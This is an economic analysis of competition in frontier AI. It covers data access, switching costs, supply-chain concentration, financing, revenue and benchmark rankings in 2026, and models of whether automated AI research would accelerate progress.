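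Both could be right about different data. Gans found that market power in AI depends largely on whether firms can trade data with one another. If a newspaper will license its archive to anyone, the archive is an expense for a new developer but hardly a barrier. YouTube's videos are more of a barrier, because Google has no obligation to license them to rivals. Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh (2025), in *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?*, reached a compatible result by modelling firms that use AI to learn from data. In their model, better AI helped data-rich firms most and increased concentration, but access to already processed data let firms with weaker AI compete. Developers can also use compute to generate synthetic training data, which makes existing archives less important and increases the advantage of having more chips.

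### What it costs a customer to leave

Flat monthly fees discourage consumers from signing up with more than one provider. Someone who pays $20 a month for one assistant has to pay another $20 to use a second properly, even for a handful of questions. Korinek and Vipra, who make this point, suggest that services offering several developers' models for a single fee could help. A business that pays by the token, by contrast, can send a tenth of its work to a second developer and its total bill will hardly change.

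Stored memory gives people another reason to stay with the assistant they already use. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, distinguishes learning across users, where everyone's data improves the product for all of them, from learning within one user, where a person's history improves it for that person. An assistant learns within one user when it remembers your projects, your family and how you like your emails written. If a year of memory is worth $5 a month to you, a rival without it has to be worth $5 a month more in other ways or charge $5 a month less.

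An assistant's stored memory of its customers helps the developer keep them, but it doesn't help win new customers, who have no memory stored anywhere. It is therefore most valuable to whichever developer signs people up first, and it gives developers a reason to sell cheaply now and charge more later. The protection may be fairly weak, because the memory is mostly text. A customer can often ask the old assistant to write out what it has stored, then paste the result into the new one.

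Companies have more to move than individual users do when they switch models. A firm that builds a customer-service agent writes instructions to suit a particular model, tests the agent for mistakes, connects it to internal records and gets approval from its lawyers and security staff. Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that companies depend more deeply on model suppliers than they did on cloud providers. Netflix ran its own code on the servers it rented from Amazon, whereas a company that builds on somebody else's model is "renting cognition", because much of the reasoning in its product takes place inside that model.

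Even so, switching costs have probably been falling. The instructions are in ordinary language, which a rival's model also understands, and coding agents can do much of the rewriting and testing. Anthropic won many large business customers in about a year, which would have been unlikely if companies found it very hard to add a supplier. Goldstein and Salib note that even strong network effects don't guarantee that a company will keep its users, since MySpace's users quickly left for Facebook.

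Routing services, which give software developers access to many companies' models through one connection, make switching easier still. On OpenRouter, one such service, no provider had more than 19% of usage in July 2026, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. That shows how people behave when switching takes almost no effort, but it's a poor guide to other customers, since those who sign up to a routing service are the most likely to shop around. An office worker whose employer already pays for Microsoft Office or Google's equivalent will tend to use the model that comes with it.

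### Who controls the chips and the cloud?

Akimitsu measures concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

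| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

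Packaging joins the processor to its memory, and lithography machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips. For AI processors, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86%, which alone would put the index at about 7,400 or more. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, so it has the bias just described. The cloud figure is based on revenue, which only approximates who owns the computing capacity.

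The monopolies at the bottom of the table aren't necessarily the greatest danger to competition among developers, because upstream monopolists have no obvious interest in seeing one developer win. ASML doesn't sell AI models, and a monopolist that only sells inputs would like to have many healthy customers bidding against each other, since a single giant buyer could bargain down its price. Nvidia's high prices take money from all developers, and its investments in several smaller ones are consistent with wanting more customers. Upstream monopolies do favour large developers in a shortage, when the chips go to whoever can order years ahead and pay in advance.

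A supplier that competes with its own customers can refuse to sell to them, serve them last or charge them more, which economists call foreclosure. The three largest cloud firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all build AI models and have all invested in developers that rent their computers, although the cloud layer is only moderately concentrated on the index. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports. For a developer without its own data centres, the risk of foreclosure may matter more than ASML's complete monopoly.

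Cloud companies can also see much of what their customers do. Kshirsagar contrasts them with railroads, which charged by weight and distance, couldn't tell which farms were most profitable and rarely went into farming. A company that sells access to an AI model can see which applications use it heavily and then build a competing one. Cloud companies may not use customers' data this way, and contracts may forbid it, but software platforms have often copied the most successful applications built on them.

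Google's own chips, called TPUs, are the best evidence that these positions need not be permanent. Google also rents them out, which Goldstein and Salib describe as a new entry into a market that Nvidia had nearly monopolised. Amazon and Microsoft have been designing chips too. But TPUs still need advanced manufacturing, packaging and memory, which remain bottlenecks for Google.

TPUs also make Google a stronger competitor in models. Suppose a processor costs $10,000 to make and Nvidia charges $30,000 for it. A company that can make an equally good one saves up to $20,000 a chip, minus design costs. Korinek and Vipra count this among the benefits of vertical integration, because removing a supplier's markup can lower the final price. But this remedy for Nvidia's dominance is available mainly to companies big enough to design their own chips.

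### Are the developers independent of their suppliers?

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predict that owners of computing power, private data and similar assets will come to dominate AI. They don't expect patents or secrecy to keep entrants out for long. Google's search engine and Amazon's shop, for example, both used technology that their competitors understood. But entrants also need complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit from an invention, and can't easily get them. Azoulay and his co-authors expect incumbents to ration these assets and push newcomers into building applications, much as Apple and Google left other firms to make apps for their phones.

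Goldstein and Salib reply that Google had all of this in 2017. It had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had plenty of money and computers. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway, which is strong evidence that owning the assets doesn't guarantee winning. But the newcomers got their computing power by taking investment from companies that owned it. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, so these incumbents acquired a share of the companies that built the best models.

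Kshirsagar describes the result as a set of coalitions in which the cloud company is the senior partner and the developer depends on it. That was a fair description of OpenAI when Microsoft was its only cloud provider, but it is less accurate now. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round in February 2026 in which OpenAI raised money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and they describe its relations with Microsoft as often hostile.

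Having more investors makes a developer less dependent on any one of them, but it has also left Amazon owning part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. When two companies compete on price, an investor with stakes in both loses on one much of what it gains on the other. Amazon controls neither company, so this may have little effect today, but counting developers as fully separate probably overstates how much competition there is.

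### Who can pay for years of losses?

The largest technology companies can pay for AI out of profits from advertising, software and online shopping. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that this lets them absorb losses while they look for products that sell. Those with cloud businesses also earn money by renting computing power to competing developers. An independent developer such as OpenAI has no such profits to draw on, so it can keep spending more than it earns only while investors expect a good return.

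Much of the investors' money comes from suppliers, an arrangement called circular financing. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on that company's chips. The chip company gets its cash back and reports $10 billion in revenue. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the company has acquired a $10 billion stake for $3 billion, while an ordinary investor would have paid $10 billion for the same shares.

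The bargain is only that good if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When chips are scarce, the company could have sold them to somebody else for $10 billion in cash, so the stake costs it the full price. Investing that much in a customer may still be sensible if the customer will buy more chips later.

Circular deals favour large developers because suppliers want customers who will place enormous orders. The deals also mean that if a developer fails, the chip company that invested in it loses both its investment and a major customer. And since the chip company's money has been paying for its own sales, its revenue may have made demand look stronger than it was.

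The industry is also taking on more debt. West (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee in June that big technology companies had for years paid for AI infrastructure largely from their revenues, but that the industry was coming to rely on complex and opaque financing. One common device is the special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that borrows money to build a data centre and leases it to a technology company. The debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet, and the AI Now Institute wants federal policymakers to ban the practice or at least investigate it. Lenders accept a lease from Microsoft or Meta as security much more readily than one from a start-up, so this kind of borrowing widens the gap between the largest companies and start-ups.

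### What a bust would do

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those that hit the railroads could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In such a crash, investors lose confidence and stop lending, and companies that have promised fixed payments run out of money. Whoever still has cash buys their assets cheaply, so there are fewer owners when demand recovers.

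Kshirsagar describes how three American industries consolidated after financial collapses. After the Panic of 1873, the railroads went through decades of bankruptcy and consolidation, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. Samuel Insull's electricity business collapsed in 1932, costing investors over $2 billion, and regional monopolies emerged from the restructuring. After the telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002, a few large carriers bought the networks of bankrupt competitors.

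AI developers have the kind of fixed payments this argument depends on. Anthropic, for example, can't cancel most of its infrastructure contracts. If its revenue stopped growing, some of its biggest creditors could be companies that already own part of it and would be natural buyers. Competition law is also more lenient towards a merger when the target would otherwise fail, so regulators would find it hardest to object during a bust. There may not even be a formal merger for them to review, as with Microsoft's 2024 deal for Inflection's staff.

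Past busts left useful infrastructure behind. Railway track lasted for decades, and internet companies grew by using fibre-optic cable that telecoms firms had laid before the crash. Kshirsagar doubts that an AI bust would do the same, because AI chips are useful for only one to three years. A newcomer could buy a bankrupt company's chips for very little and still be unable to compete with firms running the latest generation. Kshirsagar expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have enough cash to keep replacing their chips.

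One to three years may be too pessimistic an estimate of a chip's useful life, since the big cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. If chips do lose their value that quickly, the incumbents' stockpiles will soon be nearly worthless too. A newcomer could then start with current chips at whatever price they fetch after the crash, but it would lack an investor willing to pay for them. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant now waits about five years for a connection to the grid, so a data centre that already has electricity would attract a cash-rich buyer even if the machines inside were obsolete.

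The big companies might also be weaker in a crash than the railroad financiers were. They have invested in the same developers, sold them computing capacity expecting growth, and taken on lease commitments of their own. Still, a company with a profitable advertising or software business is more likely to survive a bad investment in AI than one that sells only AI.

A shake-out of this kind would leave its winners less secure than the one among digital platforms did. Facebook's users stayed largely because their friends were there, which a competitor couldn't reproduce by spending more. An AI developer that survived a bust and then cut its research budget would have an outdated model within a year or so, and its customers could move to a better one. Open-weight models that bankrupt companies had already released would still work, which would limit what the survivors could charge for ordinary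 tasks. The survivors would therefore have to keep spending, and they would be safe only as long as nobody else could raise the money to challenge them. That makes a single permanent winner less likely in AI than it was in social networking. It is easier to imagine a handful of groups with large profits from other businesses sharing the market, rather like the seven that ended up with the railroads.

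## How concentrated is frontier AI today?

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported far more revenue from AI models than anyone else, and one of them usually had the best model. But Google took first place on a leading index in October, and Chinese companies had models about as good as the best American models from six to eight months earlier.

### Who earns the money?

Anthropic's revenue figure is the most reliable, because the company had to report it to securities regulators. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told its investors it took in $10 billion over the same three months. Anthropic includes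 sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The real gap is therefore probably smaller than $7 billion.

A year earlier, OpenAI was ahead. Its third-quarter revenue almost tripled between 2025 and 2026, so it must have taken in about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, more than twice as much as Anthropic. Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026. Both companies' revenue grew by almost half in the next quarter, so Anthropic's share of their combined revenue stayed at about 63%.

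Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). That was about 1.4% of the estimate Korinek and Vipra used for the whole generative AI market that year. Headlines often give "run-rate" revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, instead of annual revenue. Anthropic's run-rate passed $47 billion in May 2026 (Willison, 2026), but its revenue for all of 2025 was only $4.6 billion.

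Google, Meta and SpaceX also sell advanced models, but they earn most of their money in other ways and there is no comparable figure for them. Even so, the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, unless all other developers together earned more than about $19 billion in the quarter, which seems unlikely. Akimitsu's much lower figure came from a routing service whose customers shop around.

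The two leaders grew by serving different customers. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in mid-2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, while OpenAI built its business on individual users of ChatGPT. They now compete more directly. OpenAI's finance chief told investors in August that the company earned more from businesses than from consumers, and Forlini reports that price cuts have been attracting software engineers to OpenAI.

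### Who has the best model?

OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023. By September 2024, many developers had passed the original GPT-4, which was then 18 months old, but fewer had matched the newest models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that one or two developers at a time had led its index for most of the period since late 2022. On a separate index from Epoch AI, OpenAI set the records in September and December 2024, Google took the lead in March 2025, and OpenAI regained it about two weeks later.

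Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Since October 2026 it has given equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category covering reasoning and factual knowledge. The January scores below come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the April ones from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the rest from the company's later announcements.

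| Date in 2026 | Highest score | Next-best developer |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, 51 | Anthropic, 49 |
| 30 April | OpenAI, 60 | Google and Anthropic, 57 |
| 17 July | Anthropic, 60 | OpenAI, 59 |
| 1 September | Anthropic, 66 | OpenAI and SpaceX, 61 |
| Later in September | Anthropic and OpenAI, 53 | Meta, 48 |
| 27 October | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 |
| 28 October | Google, 59 | Anthropic, 58 |

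Scores can be compared within a row but not always between rows, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it on 1 September. Later that month, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 53 on a revised version of the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model that put Google first in October was available only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

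In November Anthropic regained the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44.

A single model's score can vary by more than the 21-point gap between Anthropic and Meta. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, which limits how much work it does on a task, and 58 at its highest. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost rose from about $1 to $10 a task. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task. The index therefore partly measures how much computing a developer lets its model use.

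Rankings also depend on the choice of tests. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields where its makers expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on the benchmark, although Astra did badly at software engineering.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

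Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged behind American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier over that period was American. The open-weight and Chinese lags are closely related because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

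Such estimates usually measure how long ago a rival first reached a new model's score. In June 2026, for instance, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and GLM-5.2's developer may need more than 3.4 months to reach that level.

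Epoch's own figures suggest that four months may be too low. It measured the average gap in May at eight points on its index and found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the frontier takes about seven months to rise eight points. The two estimates agree only if the frontier rose much faster than usual in early 2026.

Public tests probably make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public data, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, or on similar ones, which is harder to do for a private test.

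In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best model and the best one from an open-weight developer, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, widened from three points to 12. Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The new tests also covered different skills, so the wider gaps don't prove that the earlier scores were inflated. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far behind on scientific research tasks but had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests.

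The lag also varies by subject. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute found the best open-weight models to be four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in the same field at six to seven months in October, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture-assembly photographs. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the Chinese lag at about eight months, on the grounds that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use. Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, though the lag on the hardest scientific work could well be longer.

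### What does a fixed level of ability cost?

Second Thoughts estimates that the price of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. In July 2026, four launches in eight days cut the price of ability just below the frontier by a factor of two to three. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower than Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Cheaper models were already available for less demanding work. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost four cents a task in June, when leading proprietary models cost 20 to 45 times as much, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

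The best model available has not become cheaper to use. Anthropic charged less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, but the average cost per task roughly doubled, from $13.04 to $26.54, on almost the same set of tests. The newer model presumably does more work on each task.

Customers can avoid most of this expense if they accept slightly worse results. In October OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 a task, about an eighth of what Opus 5.5 cost for a score of 58. If models were interchangeable, nobody would pay eight times as much for three points. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This competitive pressure is real, but the reduction was less than 4% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because the company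 had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice.

### Who has entered, merged or left?

Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The merger left one fewer independent developer, but the number of competitors stayed the same because SpaceX had no frontier model. Like Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok now belongs to a company with large revenues from other businesses.

In the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the course of AI. It thought Google was failing to keep pace, and saw no obvious reason to think Meta would ever produce a leading general-purpose model. It dismissed xAI as so unimportant that the company was handing one of its two giant data centres to Anthropic.

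By mid-July six developers had models scoring above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index, up from two in early June. The newcomers included SpaceX, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z AI. By September SpaceX's Grok 4.6 had matched the best OpenAI model on the index. Second Thoughts dismissed these companies too quickly, but it was right that the leaders would be hard to displace. When Artificial Analysis introduced its harder index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, though Google took first place the next day.

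SpaceX is another example of a company that competes with a developer and depends on it for revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buying computing capacity from SpaceX's AI business. SpaceX therefore earns money from Anthropic's growth even when Claude takes customers from Grok.

Starting to make models is much easier than reaching the frontier. Artificial Analysis' November chart of leading models covered 16 developers, including recent start-ups such as Reflection and Thinking Machines. A small model that Thinking Machines released that month scored 20.

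A large developer could still fail. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic is much safer in the short run, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

### What do public comparisons miss?

The indexes cover only models that outsiders can test. According to Second Thoughts, in spring 2026 Anthropic's own engineers could use its best model, Mythos, but outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity work. Tech Jack Solutions, summarising Epoch's work, notes that unreleased models of this kind could make the true lag longer than four months.

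Followers hold models back too, so the true lag is the public lag, plus the time the leader keeps a model in-house, minus the time the follower does. For example, if the public lag is four months, and the leader waits three months before release while the follower waits one, the true lag is six months. The leader's delay also gives its researchers three months with a tool that nobody else has.

Benchmarks become less informative as models master them. For the physics test in its October index, Artificial Analysis started with 70 research-level questions and dropped 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. If both could also answer the 30 dropped questions, they would have scored 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points instead of 27.

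An average score can also hide a large difference in research ability. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the overall index, against 32 for the best downloadable models. But on a test of complete scientific workflows, it succeeded 63% of the time, almost five times the 13% success rate of the best downloadable model. That difference matters to a laboratory that wants to hand over whole experiments.

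A lead of even a few points among the top models can matter for hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is the one to use for a very difficult, complex or long task. Mowshowitz also writes that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Developers that want AI to do their research have many such tasks, so they may value a small lead far more than an ordinary customer would.

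### Is this a monopoly, an oligopoly or a commodity market?

No company had a monopoly in late 2026. Anthropic was the largest seller and had the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' index, but OpenAI and Google offered close substitutes.

The case that models are becoming a commodity is stronger. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that GPT-4 cost well over ten times as much to train as GPT-3 but raised scores on a broad knowledge test only from about 70% to 86%. It also notes that DeepSeek saved money with published techniques, and that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's. If any competent team can reproduce a good model, developers should lose their pricing power, and the profits should go to companies that build products on top. The price cuts of July 2026, when six developers were bunched near the top, are what we would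 expect if this is true.

The evidence for shrinking gains is weaker than it looks, because scores cannot exceed 100% and a rise from 70% to 86% cuts wrong answers by more than half. The leading developers also haven't lost their customers to cheaper models. The paper appeared in March 2026, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion in that quarter to $17 billion in the third. Models do become something like a commodity, but this takes most of a year, and customers spend a great deal in the meantime.

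The frontier market looks like an oligopoly in which the same few companies keep changing places. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took every first place in the index results above, but the lead in both revenue and capability changed hands during 2026. It is too early to call this stable because OpenAI is losing more than it earns, and SpaceX and Meta both came close to the top within the year. Below the frontier, more than a dozen developers compete on price, and buyers who can wait several months have plenty of choice.

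## When would AI that improves AI make progress accelerate?

AI progress would accelerate if each improvement added research capacity faster than it made the next improvement harder to find. Once AI systems can do all of the research, whether this happens depends mainly on whether a number called r is above 1. Current estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1. In either case, automating research would probably cause a large one-time increase in the speed of progress.

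### The feedback loop inside one developer

Imagine a developer with a fixed stock of chips, whose AI systems can do everything its research staff do now. Some chips run copies of its best model as automated researchers, and the rest run the experiments those researchers design. If the researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computation, the developer can run twice as many of them on the same chips, so it makes its next discovery sooner. A better training method has a similar effect, because it produces a more capable model that does better research.

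But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months there are two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months and progress slows down, but if it takes three papers, they will need six weeks and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

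If progress keeps speeding up like this on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level of software and E the amount of research effort per month. A doubles when the developer can run twice as many copies of its model on the same chips, or when it makes some other improvement that helps research equally. Leaving out a constant, suppose that

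dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E

where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of E/A^b. If a fixed number of people do the research, growth slows as A rises, and only a growing research staff can keep it steady.

Automated researchers run on the software they are improving. On fixed chips, E is therefore proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

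A/A^b = A^(1−b)

This rises with A if b is less than 1 and falls if b is more than 1. Researchers usually say that progress accelerates when r is above 1, where r = 1/b is the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Solving the first equation makes A proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/b.)

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so each takes about 19% more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

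| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 months | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.9 months | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.6 months | half a day | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. At r = 1.2, the equation would make A infinite after about nine months. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point. Progress at r = 0.8 would also be fairly fast at first. If software has recently doubled every three months, as some researchers assume, ten doublings at that pace would take 30 months.

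### How large is r?

Economists can estimate r from research by people. If software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
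| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Computer vision is probably the best guide to modern AI, but even there the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which doesn't account for any change in how good the average researcher was. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough. It comes from comparing 28% annual growth in efficiency with 7% growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

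Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to include gains in capability as well as efficiency. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips can't keep increasing the compute it uses for experiments. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all of the research, the stock of chips stays constant and people don't slow progress down.

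Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the computer-vision estimate and adjusted it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
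| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Nobody can look for algorithms suited to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up more of the easy discoveries by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large guesses in opposite directions nearly cancel. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 matters most, since without it the same steps would end at about 0.6. It is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1 when full automation arrives.

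### The initial jump and the ceiling

The pace of progress also depends on the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but progress speeds up by less than that because experiments still need chips and systems working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. In their simple economic model, the faster thinking makes progress 5.5 times faster and the extra workers make it 2.8 times faster, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy gains.

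Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software can improve before reaching a ceiling. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Human learning is probably not optimal either, since people study for only part of the day, often from poor explanations, and the brain did not evolve to have the best possible learning algorithm. Allowing for this, they put the ceiling six to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first such AI, which would be six to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They admit that much of this is guesswork.

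They combined these ranges in a simulation and found about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce at least three years' worth of AI progress in one year. The chance of ten years' worth in one year was about 20%. Both figures assume full automation, constant compute and no pauses for safety checks or legal review.

Most of the speedup in these results comes from the initial jump. In Davidson and Houlden's model, extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work and have to share the same chips for experiments, so at r = 1.2 each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, instead of 11%. The model also lowers r as software nears its ceiling. With every input at its median, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings, and by then progress is only about a sixth faster than it was just after the jump. But even if software progress only stayed at eight times its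 recent speed, a year would bring about four years of overall AI progress, since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software. In the first year, the size of the jump therefore matters more than whether r is 1.2 or 0.8, though the most dramatic outcomes require both a high r and a distant ceiling.

### Better chips and more chips

A developer's stock of chips won't stay fixed forever. Davidson and colleagues estimated how strong two feedback loops involving chips would be. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, robots do the mining, building and manufacturing. All the figures below are rough.

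| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | many months, to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | years, to build factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns are better. Each doubling of research on computer hardware has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Robots that can build robots need no discoveries, since twice as many robots can build twice as much until materials run short. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. So if r for software is 0.8, an intelligence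 explosion could still happen, but it would probably take years and involve many more companies.

### Can research speed up without more compute?

Ideas for improving AI need testing, and tests use chips. If a developer has a million automated researchers but only enough chips for 100 large experiments, most of the researchers may have little to do.

Economists describe this problem using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the shortage of compute limits how much extra labour can help. The table shows how total research effort changes when labour increases and compute stays the same, if the two start out equally important.

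| Elasticity | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | effort × 30 | effort × 2,550 |
| 1 | effort × 10 | effort × 100 |
| 0.5 | effort × 1.98 | effort × 2 |

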